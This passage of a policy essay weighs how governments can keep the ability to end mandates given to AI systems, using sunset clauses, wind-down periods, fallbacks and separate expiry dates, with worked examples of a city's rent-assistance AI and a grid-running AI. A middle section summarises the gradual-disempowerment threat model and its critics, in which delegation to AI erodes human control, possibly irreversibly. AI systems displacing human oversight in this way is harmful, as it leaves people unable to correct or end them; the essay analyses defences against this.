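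The formula also suggests that a delegator should focus on slowing the growth of the harm a lapse would cause. If that harm doubles every 8 months, halving its starting level delays the problem by only 8 months, as does doubling the amount the delegator will tolerate. Slowing the growth so that the harm doubles every 16 months delays the problem by two years.

One of the formula's two doubtful assumptions is that the cost keeps doubling. Once AI decides every application for rent assistance, the city has no more applications to hand over. The cost may still rise for a while as caseworkers leave, but it could level off. If it levels off at six times its starting level and the city is willing to bear up to eight times, renewal never becomes a formality.

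The other assumption is that T stays the same. A city that learns its AI has wrongly refused thousands of families will put up with more disruption to get rid of it than a city that finds a few small errors. Renewal is a formality only if the disruption from a lapse exceeds what the city would accept after the worst review it could plausibly receive. For a bad enough system, that might take many more than three doublings.

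Some statutory programs, such as state prisons, also begin with a lapse cost above T, so an AI mandate can't reach that point sooner than they do. The comparison makes more sense for programs that began small, such as a new subsidy or surveillance power.

### Gradual Disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues argue much more broadly that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and run offices. If AI replaces people in these roles, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

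Companies and officials could bring this process about by choosing the cheaper or faster option each time, even if no AI system seeks power. Companies that profit could then spend some of the money lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss of human influence would become effectively irreversible and might lead to extinction.

The formula assumes the delegator's own abilities don't change, but the argument from Kulveit and colleagues suggests they could. They expect politicians to rely on AI for advice about which laws to pass and how to write them, and think that any review of AI decisions may depend on more AI. A city council could then keep its vote on renewal but have nobody who could judge the system or design an alternative. It might renew even if a lapse would still be bearable, because it couldn't tell.

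The argument is mostly conceptual. The oil states are a real example of governments that need their citizens less, but they don't show how fast AI would have the same effect. One critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that these risks are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend). It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

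Other critics doubt that people would let it happen. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power when companies today mostly work for their benefit, and why a politician couldn't win an election by promising to stop a system that was leaving people to starve. The commenter wants a concrete story in which every step is plausible.

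These are good objections to the prediction of extinction but weaker ones to the claim about mandates. Even if a system is aligned and works well, the city may be unable to refuse the next contract, whatever the supplier asks for. Voters would notice if rent payments stopped, but a vote can't produce trained caseworkers by the following month. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether we could deal with the problems as they emerge. That is reasonable if waiting does little harm, but not if acting becomes twice as hard every eight months.

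The disagreement about rivals may be harder to settle. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors says that even fully aligned AI representatives might fail to solve collective action problems, in which everyone would be better off if all stopped but nobody wants to stop alone. In his example, neighboring states are in an arms race, and their AI diplomats might negotiate an end to it or compete to be the first to commit to threats. He is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether these problems get easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. If they get easier, competing companies could agree to give up a mandate together, which would remove much of the pressure from rivals.

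Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and neglect resistance. Textile workers broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organizing than the workers earlier machines replaced. Resistance could make a delegator refuse renewal early, while letting the mandate lapse would still do little harm. But the machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machines, so early protest doesn't guarantee that a delegator will refuse renewal early.

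### Reasons to think AI would be easier to end

Companies often replace AI models, and most users cope. Even the Pentagon managed to replace Claude during a war. A statutory program rarely has a competitor that could take over its work within months.

An AI system is also easier to restart than a closed coal plant, because a company can keep a copy and switch it back on within hours. Suppose a lapse costs the city $100,000 a day. A mistaken lapse would cost $18 million if the city needed 180 days to restore the old arrangement, but $200,000 if it needed two. At the lower cost, the city could afford to refuse renewal just to find out what happened.

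Ending an AI mandate may also be politically easier than ending a statutory program. Programs such as flood insurance have staff who want to keep their jobs and beneficiaries who vote. An AI system can't vote or join a union, and tenants presumably care more about getting their rent assistance than about whether an AI approves it. Public employees whose jobs are at risk from the mandate may campaign to end it.

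Together, these are strong reasons to expect many AI mandates to remain easier to end than old statutory programs. They apply best to a new mandate with several possible suppliers, in an office that still employs people who can do the work, and they weaken as the mandate ages.

A quick restart helps only if the city is willing to use the same system again. If the city refused renewal because the AI was unfair or unsafe, switching it back on would bring the problem back. The city would need people to decide applications until someone fixed the system, which might take months. Restoring legal authority can also take much longer than restarting software, as the long lapse of Section 702 shows.

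AI mandates can also gain support among voters. Jedlička imagines a bloc of people whose living depends on AI, including employees of AI companies, service firms and infrastructure businesses, who could join the companies' owners in defending it. He thinks an opposing bloc of people who had lost jobs or autonomy is equally plausible, so he isn't predicting that the defenders would win. People who benefit from a mandate may also come to oppose ending it. A tenant used to getting a decision in a minute will probably object to waiting a month, even if she never cared who made the decision.

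### Replacing a model without giving up AI

Frequent replacement of models is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose losing its current supplier would do a city 1 unit of harm, because a rival could take over by Monday, while losing the AI mandate altogether would do it 6. The city can believably threaten to change suppliers, so the supplier can't demand much. This city is therefore better off than the one in the original worked example, which had to accept terms that did it 6 units of harm.

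Even if the city changed suppliers every year for ten years, it could still end up with nobody who could decide an application. Each change would prove that the supplier was replaceable, but wouldn't test whether the city could do without AI. Easy replacement might even speed up the loss of staff, because a city that can always find another model has less reason to pay for caseworkers as a backup.

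The difference matters most when something affects every model at once. A court might rule that a person has to decide each application, or researchers might find a flaw that all the leading models share. In either case, the city's list of alternative suppliers would be useless. None of the withdrawals from 2023 to 2026 put a user in that position.

A city that uses AI to decide applications could track its dependence by estimating, at each renewal, how long it would take to decide a month's applications without AI, and checking the estimate by doing a small sample by hand. If the estimate rose from five weeks at the first renewal to ten at the second, the city would know roughly how fast its dependence was growing. It could then work out how many renewals it had left before refusing to renew became too disruptive.

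## Wind-down periods and fallback arrangements

A city that tracks its dependence on AI can also prepare for a lapse, so that refusing renewal does less harm. In a wind-down period, the system keeps working in reduced form for a set time after its authority expires, while the city replaces it or closes the service. A fallback is a prepared way of doing the work without the system, even if slower or less accurate.

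A wind-down suits a city that wants to switch to a better supplier or return the work to caseworkers. It is a poor choice if the city refused renewal because the system was wrongly turning families away, since the errors would continue until the wind-down ended. In that case, the city would need a fallback it could start using the same day.

### Designing a wind-down

Colorado's 1976 sunset law gave every agency that failed to win an extension one year to close its affairs. A single period is simple, but a barber licensing board might close in a month, while a city might need much longer to rebuild a benefits office. It makes more sense to base the period on an estimate of how long the replacement will take to set up.

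New uses of a power should usually stop on the day it expires, or dependence on it may keep growing during the wind-down. Section 702 is looser, because after it expires the agencies can presumably still add targets under the existing court approval.

The delegator should also agree on the price of the wind-down when it first grants the authority. By the time the authority expires, the delegate may be the only one who can do the work and can charge more for it, as Talen did in Baltimore. A supplier that has lost the contract has little reason to keep its best engineers on the job, so the contract could hold back part of the payment until the handover is complete.

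Someone also has to supervise a delegate that is about to leave. The surveillance court kept this role when Section 702 lapsed. According to the campaign group Demand Progress (2026), the court approved the program in March but warned of possible deficiencies in certain techniques. The government had until 16 April to fix them or appeal.

The delegate should not be able to lengthen the wind-down by getting a new approval shortly before its authority lapses. Under Section 702's transition clause, each court approval lasts until its own expiry date, so the length of the wind-down depends on when the court last approved the program. The court did so on 17 March 2026, about a month before the statute's original deadline of 20 April, so collection could continue for almost 11 months after that deadline. If the latest approval had been an older one with a month left, collection could have continued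 for only that month.

*Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities* reports that the government has also sought early renewals before previous deadlines. The agencies and the court can therefore lengthen the wind-down without asking Congress.

Congress could prevent this by counting the wind-down period from the date the statute expires. For example, the law could end every approval 90 days after a lapse, regardless of when the court granted it. With a lapse on 12 June, collection under Section 702 would then have stopped on 10 September 2026. Congress could still extend the statute, but the agencies could not prolong collection by going to the court early.

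### Calculating the gap

Suppose the city's AI system decides 1,000 applications a month, and hiring and training enough caseworkers to replace it would take nine months. If the city starts hiring when the mandate expires, a three-month wind-down leaves a six-month gap in which 6,000 applications go undecided.

Now suppose the city has kept four experienced caseworkers, who can each decide 100 applications a month. The gap still lasts six months, but the caseworkers provide a reduced service of 400 decisions a month, so only 3,600 applications go undecided.

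| Arrangement | Months without full service | Applications left undecided |
|---|---|---|
| AI stops at the deadline | 9 | 9,000 |
| Three-month wind-down | 6 | 6,000 |
| Wind-down and four caseworkers | 6 | 3,600 |
| Wind-down, with hiring begun six months before the deadline | 0 | 0 |

The reduced service can prevent more harm than these totals suggest, because the caseworkers can take the most urgent applications first. Suppose 1,000 people apply each month, and waiting does 10 points of harm to each of the 300 who could be evicted in the meantime and 1 point to each of the other 700. With no service, each month's applicants suffer 3,700 points of harm. If the caseworkers decide all 300 urgent applications and 100 of the others, the harm falls to 600 points, so the city prevents 84 percent of the harm with 40 percent of its normal capacity.

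The backlog will outlast the gap, however. If the new office can decide 1,200 applications a month and 1,000 new ones keep arriving, it will need 18 months to clear the backlog of 3,600. The four caseworkers may also have to train the recruits, which would slow them down. If this delays full service by a month, 4,200 applications will go undecided, which is still far fewer than 6,000.

Starting early closes the gap completely, but the city would have to begin hiring before it knew whether it would renew. If it renewed, it would have paid for up to six months of recruitment and training it didn't need.

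### How a large bank is meant to fail

Large banks have some of the most detailed fallback plans. A bank's license doesn't usually expire, but a government that can't let a bank fail has the same problem as a city that can't refuse renewal: the bank can take risks, expecting to be rescued.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to file resolution plans, often called living wills, that describe how they could go through bankruptcy in an orderly way. According to the Federal Reserve (2025), the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones had to file by 1 July 2025.

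The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023) describes how Switzerland divides the planning among several documents. The bank writes a recovery plan for surviving a crisis without government help, and FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, must approve it. FINMA writes the resolution plan for restructuring the bank or closing parts of it. The bank also writes an emergency plan for keeping its most important Swiss services running. FINMA's *UBS resolution report* (2025) explains that this plan is for use if both recovery and resolution fail.

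The main tool in a resolution is a bail-in, which makes investors cover the losses. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion. It owes $80 billion to depositors and $12 billion to holders of its bail-in bonds, which leaves $8 billion for shareholders. If the bank loses $10 billion, its assets are worth $2 billion less than it owes. The regulator cancels the old shares and turns the bonds into new ones. The bank now owes only the $80 billion in deposits, has $10 billion of capital, and belongs to its former bondholders. Depositors lose nothing, and the bank can keep operating.

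A big international bank has subsidiaries in many countries, and separate proceedings in each would be chaotic. The regulator in the bank's home country can instead carry out the bail-in at the parent company and leave the subsidiaries open. New managers then sell or close the parts that don't fit the bank's new business. The bank may still need large loans from the central bank, because new capital doesn't stop customers from withdrawing their money.

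### Credit Suisse in March 2023

After years of scandals and poor results at Credit Suisse, customers and trading partners withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in early October 2022, according to *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally. Withdrawals surged again in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States.

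FINMA had been preparing for a resolution of Credit Suisse since the summer of 2022. It had valued the bank twice and worked through the legal problems with foreign regulators, who received near-final documents on Saturday 18 March. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders and added about 73 billion francs of capital. The bank would have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

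On Sunday the Swiss authorities instead announced that UBS, the country's other big international bank, would take over Credit Suisse. The government used an emergency decree to stop shareholders of either bank from voting on the deal. The central bank offered the two banks credit of up to 250 billion francs, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first 5 billion. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs while holders of its riskiest bonds lost about 16 billion.

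UBS ended the loss guarantee in August without using it, and the government earned 200 million francs in fees from its guarantees. Resolution would also have needed emergency law, central bank loans and a government guarantee for some of those loans, so both options involved public support.

Swiss officials feared that resolution might set off a global financial crisis. It also posed a legal problem because some bondholders lived in the United States, where companies must register new shares or qualify for an exemption, and nobody could register them over a weekend. FINMA had worked with the American regulator and was reasonably confident of an exemption, but no bank of this size had tried to use one.

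Most people interviewed by the Expert Group on Banking Stability thought these risks were manageable. The Financial Stability Board also concluded that the plan was ready, and reported that FINMA would have used it that Sunday if the merger talks had failed. A parliamentary inquiry later found that the merger helped prevent a global financial crisis (reported in Wenger 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*). Both conclusions could be right, since the merger's success doesn't prove that resolution would have failed.

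I think the most useful lesson for other delegators is that the plan didn't fit the crisis very well. A bail-in mainly repairs a bank that has lost too much capital. Credit Suisse had enough capital but had lost its customers' trust, and FINMA doubted that resolution would restore it quickly. The plan was also inflexible. The Expert Group on Banking Stability suggests that moving the business to a temporary "bridge bank", as American plans do, might have given FINMA more time to sell parts of Credit Suisse or arrange a merger.

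UBS can't use the same fallback, because Switzerland has no other bank of that size to take it over. FINMA's *Recovery and resolution*, part of its annual report for 2025, judges that resolving UBS is feasible but finds the bank's emergency plan "currently not ready to be implemented". FINMA wants to add other options, including a sale of the whole group.

### Objections to softening a lapse

A wind-down may remove the pressure to decide. For example, collection under Section 702 continued after it lapsed, and almost six months later Congress still hadn't renewed or replaced it. But much of the pressure at a hard deadline falls on the delegator, who may accept bad terms to avoid a crisis. A wind-down can keep some pressure on both sides if it has a fixed end and the service shrinks in steps. The city could move a third of its applications to caseworkers after each month of a three-month wind-down.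 The supplier would lose business from the start, and the city would soon find out whether its preparations were working.

Fallbacks also cost money every year, even if nobody uses them. Some regulators think banks already do too much planning. Jonathan Gould, who supervises national banks in the United States, abstained from the vote to release feedback on the 2025 plans because he saw problems with the process (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback*, 2026). In June the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and handles failed banks, proposed reducing the planning requirements for big banks (Sanneh, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*, 2026).

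A fallback can be worth its cost to a city even if it is never used. In the earlier worked example, cutting the city's lapse cost from 6 to 3 lowered the terms the supplier could demand by the same amount. Even if this fallback cost the city 1 point per contract, the city would lose 4 points in total instead of 6. This argument is weaker if competition between suppliers already keeps the terms low. The fallback would then mainly protect against something that affected every AI system at once, and the city might reasonably decide to buy less protection.

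The most serious objection is that an unused fallback may not work. The Swiss regulator FINMA gave Credit Suisse full marks for its resolution planning months before the bank's rescue, according to Al Arabiya English's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). American regulators found no shortcomings in any of the 64 resolution plans due in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Those plans may well be good, and four of the banks had fixed weaknesses that the regulators found in 2023. But after Credit Suisse, a clean report isn't strong evidence that anyone would use the plans.

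The best reply is to use the fallback regularly on a small scale. A city can easily decide some applications without AI, whereas nobody can put a bank through a trial bankruptcy. Practice alone may not be enough, because regulators had rehearsed the Credit Suisse plan and the authorities still preferred something else. The officials who would have to order the switch should therefore take part in the tests and say in advance what would stop them from ordering it.

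### What an AI mandate would need

A wind-down would require the city's contract to oblige the supplier to keep the system running for a fixed period at a price agreed at the start. The city would need the right to end the period early if the system proved unsafe, and to bar the system from taking on new kinds of cases. It would also need someone on its own staff who could check the system's decisions until the last day.

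A fallback needs people who still know how to do the work. The four caseworkers in the example could stay in practice by deciding 50 randomly chosen applications a month without seeing the AI's answers. This would take about an eighth of their time, leaving the rest for appeals and other work they could put aside in an emergency. Comparing their decisions with the system's would also help the city review the system's accuracy. The four could run the reduced service and train others, though they couldn't replace the whole system.

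Caseworkers also need records they can read without the AI system. For each tenant, the city should keep files on its own computers containing the application, the evidence, the decision, the rule behind it and any unfinished steps. A score from the model would do little to help a caseworker explain a refusal. The city could test the records by asking caseworkers to complete 20 half-finished applications with the AI switched off.

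The Financial Stability Board found that having information ready for possible buyers and workable plans for keeping key staff was critical when three regional American banks failed in early 2023. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that Travis Hill, the FDIC's chairman, wants banks to spend less effort on long written plans and more on making sure that officials can quickly get essential operating data in a failure.

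Finally, the reduced mode must not rely on the system it replaces. A simpler version of the same model would probably share its flaws, and a rival's model would not help if a court required a person to make each decision. Software that reads payroll records could also fail if it ran through the supplier's account. The city could instead extend each tenant's assistance at the current amount for three months and check eligibility later. Some tenants would receive too much, but the city could make the payments with a list of names and its ordinary payment system, leaving caseworkers free to help tenants whose circumstances had changed.

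## Separate expiry dates, narrower defaults and separate votes

A fallback reduces the harm of refusing renewal. A delegator can also write the expiry terms so that a refusal ends only part of the power, or so that renewal gets its own vote.

### Separate dates for separate powers

An unbundled sunset gives each part of a power its own expiry date and vote. Colorado does this with its Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies, towing firms and thousands of other businesses. The state's sunset law, reproduced in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 24-34-104*, lists 1 September 2025 as the expiry date for the commission's regulation of towing and 1 September 2026 for the commission itself. Legislators who thought the towing rules were useless could end them without affecting electricity regulation. When British legislators voted on the Coronavirus Act as a whole, they could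 not end one part and keep the rest.

*The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) describes an Australian law that needed separate expiry dates. In 2003 the federal parliament allowed ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, to obtain warrants to question people about terrorism and to detain them for up to seven days. Both powers were due to expire on the same date. In 2012 Bret Walker, the official who reviews such laws, recommended keeping the questioning power because it was effective. He opposed the detention power because he had found no case, real or hypothetical, in which only detention would work. ASIO had never asked to detain anyone. Parliament extended both powers anyway. It might still have extended both if it had voted on them separately, but ministers would have had to defend detention without relying on the value of questioning.

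Separate dates matter more than separate votes. Suppose that losing the essential part of a power would leave a delegator 6 points worse off, while losing the disputed part would leave it 3 points better off. If both parts expire on the same day, the delegate can insist on renewing both or neither. A complete lapse would leave the delegator 3 points worse off, so it renews both. Holding two votes that day wouldn't help if the delegate refused to do the essential work without the disputed part. But if the essential part has two years left to run, the delegator can let the disputed part lapse and gain 3 points.

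The delegate may still demand the disputed part back when the essential part expires. It may also claim that the parts can't be separated. The US government made a similar claim about bulk phone records, but in 2015 Congress separated searching the records from holding them. A delegator can test such a claim by switching off the disputed part for a few weeks while the rest keeps running. The delegator should write this test into the original grant, because a delegate that expects to lose one part has a reason to make the other parts depend on it.

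### Letting a power shrink

Under a narrowing default, a power that the delegator doesn't renew reverts to a narrower version. Section 215 had such a default. When it lapsed in 2020, the FBI kept a narrower power to request business records.

In the example of the city and its AI supplier, the city would lose 6 from a complete lapse. Suppose it would lose only 2 if the system kept deciding the simplest applications. The supplier then can't get the city to accept terms that are worse for it than a loss of 2. But the supplier also has less to fear, because it would keep some of the work. If it would lose 7 from a complete lapse and only 3 under the narrower default, the combined loss falls from 13 to 5, which is below the 10 needed for a deal. The parties would have agreed under the threat of a complete lapse, but under the narrower default they don't, and the system's power shrinks. A narrower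 default therefore makes failure to agree more likely and less harmful.

Most of the argument will be about what belongs in the core. A delegate will want the core to include nearly everything, but then refusing to renew achieves very little, and the delegate may even prefer the default to a renewal with new limits. The core should be small enough that the delegate still wants a renewal, and the delegator should define it at the start, when saying no is easier.

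### Abolition on a schedule in Texas

Texas has tested sunsets for longer than almost any other government. Its legislature can renew an agency for up to 12 years at a time, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2023). If it doesn't, the agency has up to a year to shut down and normally keeps its full powers until it closes. The governor can assign any law the agency enforced to another agency if the law is still in force.

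The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programs outright and abolished another 54 while merging them or transferring their work. Outright abolition followed about 7 percent of reviews. Texas had earlier reported 44 abolitions for 1978 to 2001 alone, so the commission has presumably changed how it counts them. The number of outright abolitions was already 42 in September 2023, so none of the dozen reviews since then led to one.

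Texas has found it easier to remove parts of an agency's work than to abolish the whole agency. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, the sunset process eliminated 68 types of license, registration and permit for low-risk jobs such as training guard dogs. More than 100,000 people and businesses held them. This supports unbundling, since a legislature can stop licensing guard dog trainers without closing the department that issues the licenses.

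The Texas Lottery Commission is the latest agency to be abolished. In 2025, after investigations into two huge jackpots, one of which a group had won in 2023 by buying almost every possible combination of numbers, the legislature declined to renew the commission and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department. The House voted 71 to 58 against ending the lottery itself, according to The Texas Tribune's *Legislature clears the way for Texas Lottery to continue* (2025). Employees were to stay more or less where they were, The Texas Tribune's *Spared from dissolution, Texas Lottery gets a second chance under new management* (2025) reports, but the law added new restrictions on the game. Separating the two decisions probably made it easier for Texas to replace the delegate and keep the function.

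### The 2017 standoff

Near the end of each session, the Texas legislature usually passes a "safety net" bill that keeps a list of agencies open. In May 2017, conservative House members delayed other business until the House missed its chance to pass its version, leaving only the Senate's. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who runs the Senate, said he wouldn't move the bill until the House acted on a property tax bill and a bill restricting which bathrooms transgender people could use, according to The Texas Tribune (2017).

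Five boards were at risk, including the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. House members tried to save them by adding an extension to two other bills, but the Senate refused to accept it (The Austin Chronicle's *Lege Lines*, 2017).

The year allowed for closing an agency applied to the Medical Board but not to the Medical Practice Act, the law that the board enforces, so it did little to weaken Patrick's threat. The act would have expired on 1 September (Texas Medical Association's *Medical Board Renewed; Special Session Ends*). The board would formally have kept its powers but had no law to enforce, and the governor would have had no surviving law to assign to anyone else. Joey Longley, a former director of the sunset commission, warned that anybody could then call themselves a doctor. The Texas Tribune's *Here’s everything you need to know about the must-pass “sunset" bills* (2017)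 reports a Republican senator's objection that the House's rescue would extend the boards but not the laws. Separate expiry dates can therefore do harm if one part of a power is useless without another.

Governor Greg Abbott called a special session that began in July. He put the boards first on the agenda and then added 19 other items, including Patrick's two priorities. In August the House approved the board bills unanimously, according to Associated Press (2017). Patrick's threat won him another month to argue for his priorities, but neither the bathroom bill nor the property tax bill became law. The property tax bill died when the House adjourned early and the Senate rejected the House's version (Texas Association of Dairymen's *Legislative Line* (2017)).

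The unanimous vote suggests that hardly anyone wanted to close the boards. Patrick had leverage because he could decide whether the Senate voted on them.

Two years later, a bill to renew the state plumbing board unexpectedly died on the House floor. Abbott kept the board open with disaster powers he was still using after Hurricane Harvey, which had struck in August 2017. His order, included in the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Takes Action To Keep Texas State Board Of Plumbing Examiners*, suspended the board's abolition until May 2021 and described its role as "indispensable". Texas did need qualified plumbers to rebuild, but Jonathan Stickland, a state representative, had a point when he called the order a "massive expansion of executive power". If a governor can use a two-year-old hurricane to keep a licensing board open, legislators can't be sure that any agency will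 close when they decline to renew it.

### Guaranteed votes and limits on stopgaps

A guaranteed separate vote would have taken away most of Patrick's leverage. Each renewal would get its own bill, and the chamber would have to vote on it by a fixed date. The same legal default would apply if renewal failed, but members could vote against renewal without also rejecting a defense budget, and a leader couldn't hold the bill back.

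Colorado has half of this rule. A committee can't renew more than one agency in a bill, and the bill's title must name the agency. But legislators can amend a sunset bill like any other (Colorado General Assembly's *The Sunset Process*), and the law lets them deal with the agency in other legislation. Party leaders would resist a stricter rule because separate bills take time, which was Senator Rounds's reason for putting Section 702 in the defense bill. Agencies that might lose a separate vote would also resist it. A chamber can often waive its own rules, so the rule should at least require a recorded vote on any waiver.

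A limit on consecutive stopgaps would remove another way of avoiding a decision. If Congress had been limited to two short extensions in a row, it couldn't have extended flood insurance 36 times. After the second, it would have had to agree on a full renewal or accept the default. A party that likes the current terms would oppose the limit, because it could no longer keep them by repeatedly postponing the decision.

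A limit on the number of extensions could backfire if the default were a complete lapse, since the final deadline would favor whichever side feared a lapse less, as it does with the debt ceiling. Having the power shrink to its core after the last extension would be safer. Legislators could also evade the limit by making each extension a year long, or by letting the power lapse for a day and restarting the count. A limit on the total length of all extensions since the last full renewal would prevent both. An ordinary statute cannot stop a legislature from passing a new law that sets such a limit aside. The limit would bind a regulator or a city council more firmly, because neither can change the statute it works under.

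### Do sunsets on regulators invite sabotage?

In *Punishing the Innocent*, published in The Regulatory Review, law professor Richard Parker objects to a proposal by law professors Jonathan Adler and Christopher Walker for Congress to renew regulatory laws regularly and sometimes give them expiry dates. Parker argues that Congress is too paralyzed to renew the laws in time, and that voters can't easily punish it for failing because each votes only for their own representatives, whom they may like even if they despise Congress. If the laws lapsed, the public would lose protection from pollution or dangerous cars because legislators hadn't done their jobs.

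The Texas standoff fits this argument well, since a dispute about bathrooms and taxes threatened the licensing of doctors. A renewal also gives regulated companies a known date on which to press for changes. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature renewed the Public Utilities Commission without some contentious provisions, after pushback from the electricity company Xcel Energy and a coalition of business and labor groups (KUNC's *Bill reauthorizing utilities commission passes, stripped of some contentious provisions* (2026)). The commission got seven more years instead of the 11 in the original bill. By contrast, the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which wants smaller government, complains that special interests have used must-pass sunset bills to enlarge agencies.

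In The Regulatory Review's *A Reply to Our Interlocutors* (2020), Adler and Walker say they never wanted sunsets on everything, which they call "foolish". They want Congress to choose a "sunset default" to suit each program. They admit that Congress lacks staff, and hope that regular renewals would push it to hire more. Other defenses of sunsets, such as the Mercatus Center's *A Sensible Sunset Review Process for Kansas*, argue that officials often don't take reviews seriously without an expiry date to enforce them. Congress also ignores some expiry dates when missing them has no consequences. Adler and Walker's opening essay in The Regulatory Review cites 971 expired spending authorizations, and notes that Congress often keeps funding programs without renewing them.

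Parker's objection is strongest against a complete lapse. He describes a version of the proposal that would stop an agency from issuing new regulations but let it enforce existing ones. Under this narrowing default, the Environmental Protection Agency could still enforce its current limits on toxic emissions. But Parker also mentions a 1944 public health law that lets officials detain people with diseases unknown when it passed, such as Ebola. A ban on new rules would do the most harm when a new disease appeared. The core should therefore include some power to deal with new emergencies, with its own short time limit.

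### Expiry terms for an AI system that runs a power grid

Texas exempts one river authority's management of electricity generation and transmission from sunset review. The exemption avoids the risk of a blackout at the deadline, but it gives up the review. The terms below are meant to keep the review while avoiding that risk.

Suppose a regulator lets an AI system run much of a regional grid from 1 April 2027. The deadlines fall in April and October, when mild weather usually keeps demand low.

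| Function | Expires | Default without renewal | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the safe limits on power lines | 1 October 2028 | Limits return to the last ones that engineers approved | Fixed limits for each season |
| Cutting power to large customers in a shortage | 1 April 2029 | The system recommends cuts and a human operator decides | Extra reserves and a fixed list of customers |
| Scheduling repairs | 1 October 2030 | Approved repairs go ahead, but the system schedules no new ones | Engineers with ordinary planning software |
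| Setting each plant's output every five minutes | 1 April 2031 | An operator approves each set of instructions for six months, then the system stops | Conventional software that staff already use one day a month |
| Forecasting demand and wind and solar output | 1 April 2032 | Forecasts continue as advice for a year, then stop | Forecasts from another supplier |

The regulator's board must vote on each function separately, at least 60 days before it expires. Short extensions of any one function can't add up to more than 90 days. Forecasting expires later than the setting of plants' output because setting output depends on forecasts. This order avoids the mistake Texas made with its Medical Board.

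In late 2028 the regulator reviews the system's power to cut off large customers. It finds that the system keeps cutting off the same few factories because they respond fastest, and it wants people to make these decisions. The supplier replies that it can't separate this function from the others. The system sets the plants' output on the assumption that it can cut 300 megawatts of demand within seconds.

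The supplier is right that the grid would need something in place of those cuts. The regulator could pay for 300 megawatts of extra reserves during the 500 hours a year when supplies are tightest. At a hypothetical price of $20 per megawatt-hour, this would cost $3 million a year. The grid operator switches the function off for two weeks and uses reserves, and the rest of the system works normally. Because two mild weeks don't prove that this would work in a heat wave, the operator also simulates the worst days of the previous summer.

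The board votes against renewal in January 2029. On 1 April the system loses its authority to cut anyone off, and from then on it sends recommendations to an operator. If the operator needs a few minutes to decide, the reserves cover the shortfall in the meantime. The system continues to set the plants' output, forecast demand and schedule repairs.

Suppose a lapse of the whole mandate would have cost $60 million a year. With a single expiry date, the regulator would have had to risk that loss to end a function it could replace for $3 million.

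In 2031, the supplier could try again by refusing to keep setting the plants' output unless it gets this power back. If the regulator refuses, operators will have to approve 288 sets of instructions a day for six months. Nobody can check that many carefully, so the staff should use the six months to move to the conventional software, a few more hours each day. That software may select more expensive plants, and customers would pay the difference. Because the regulator has this alternative, the supplier can't charge much more than its system saves.

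The regulator's terms couldn't stop a government from using an emergency law to keep the system in charge, as Abbott did for the plumbers. But the government would have to explain why the region couldn't rely on software its own staff had used every month for four years.
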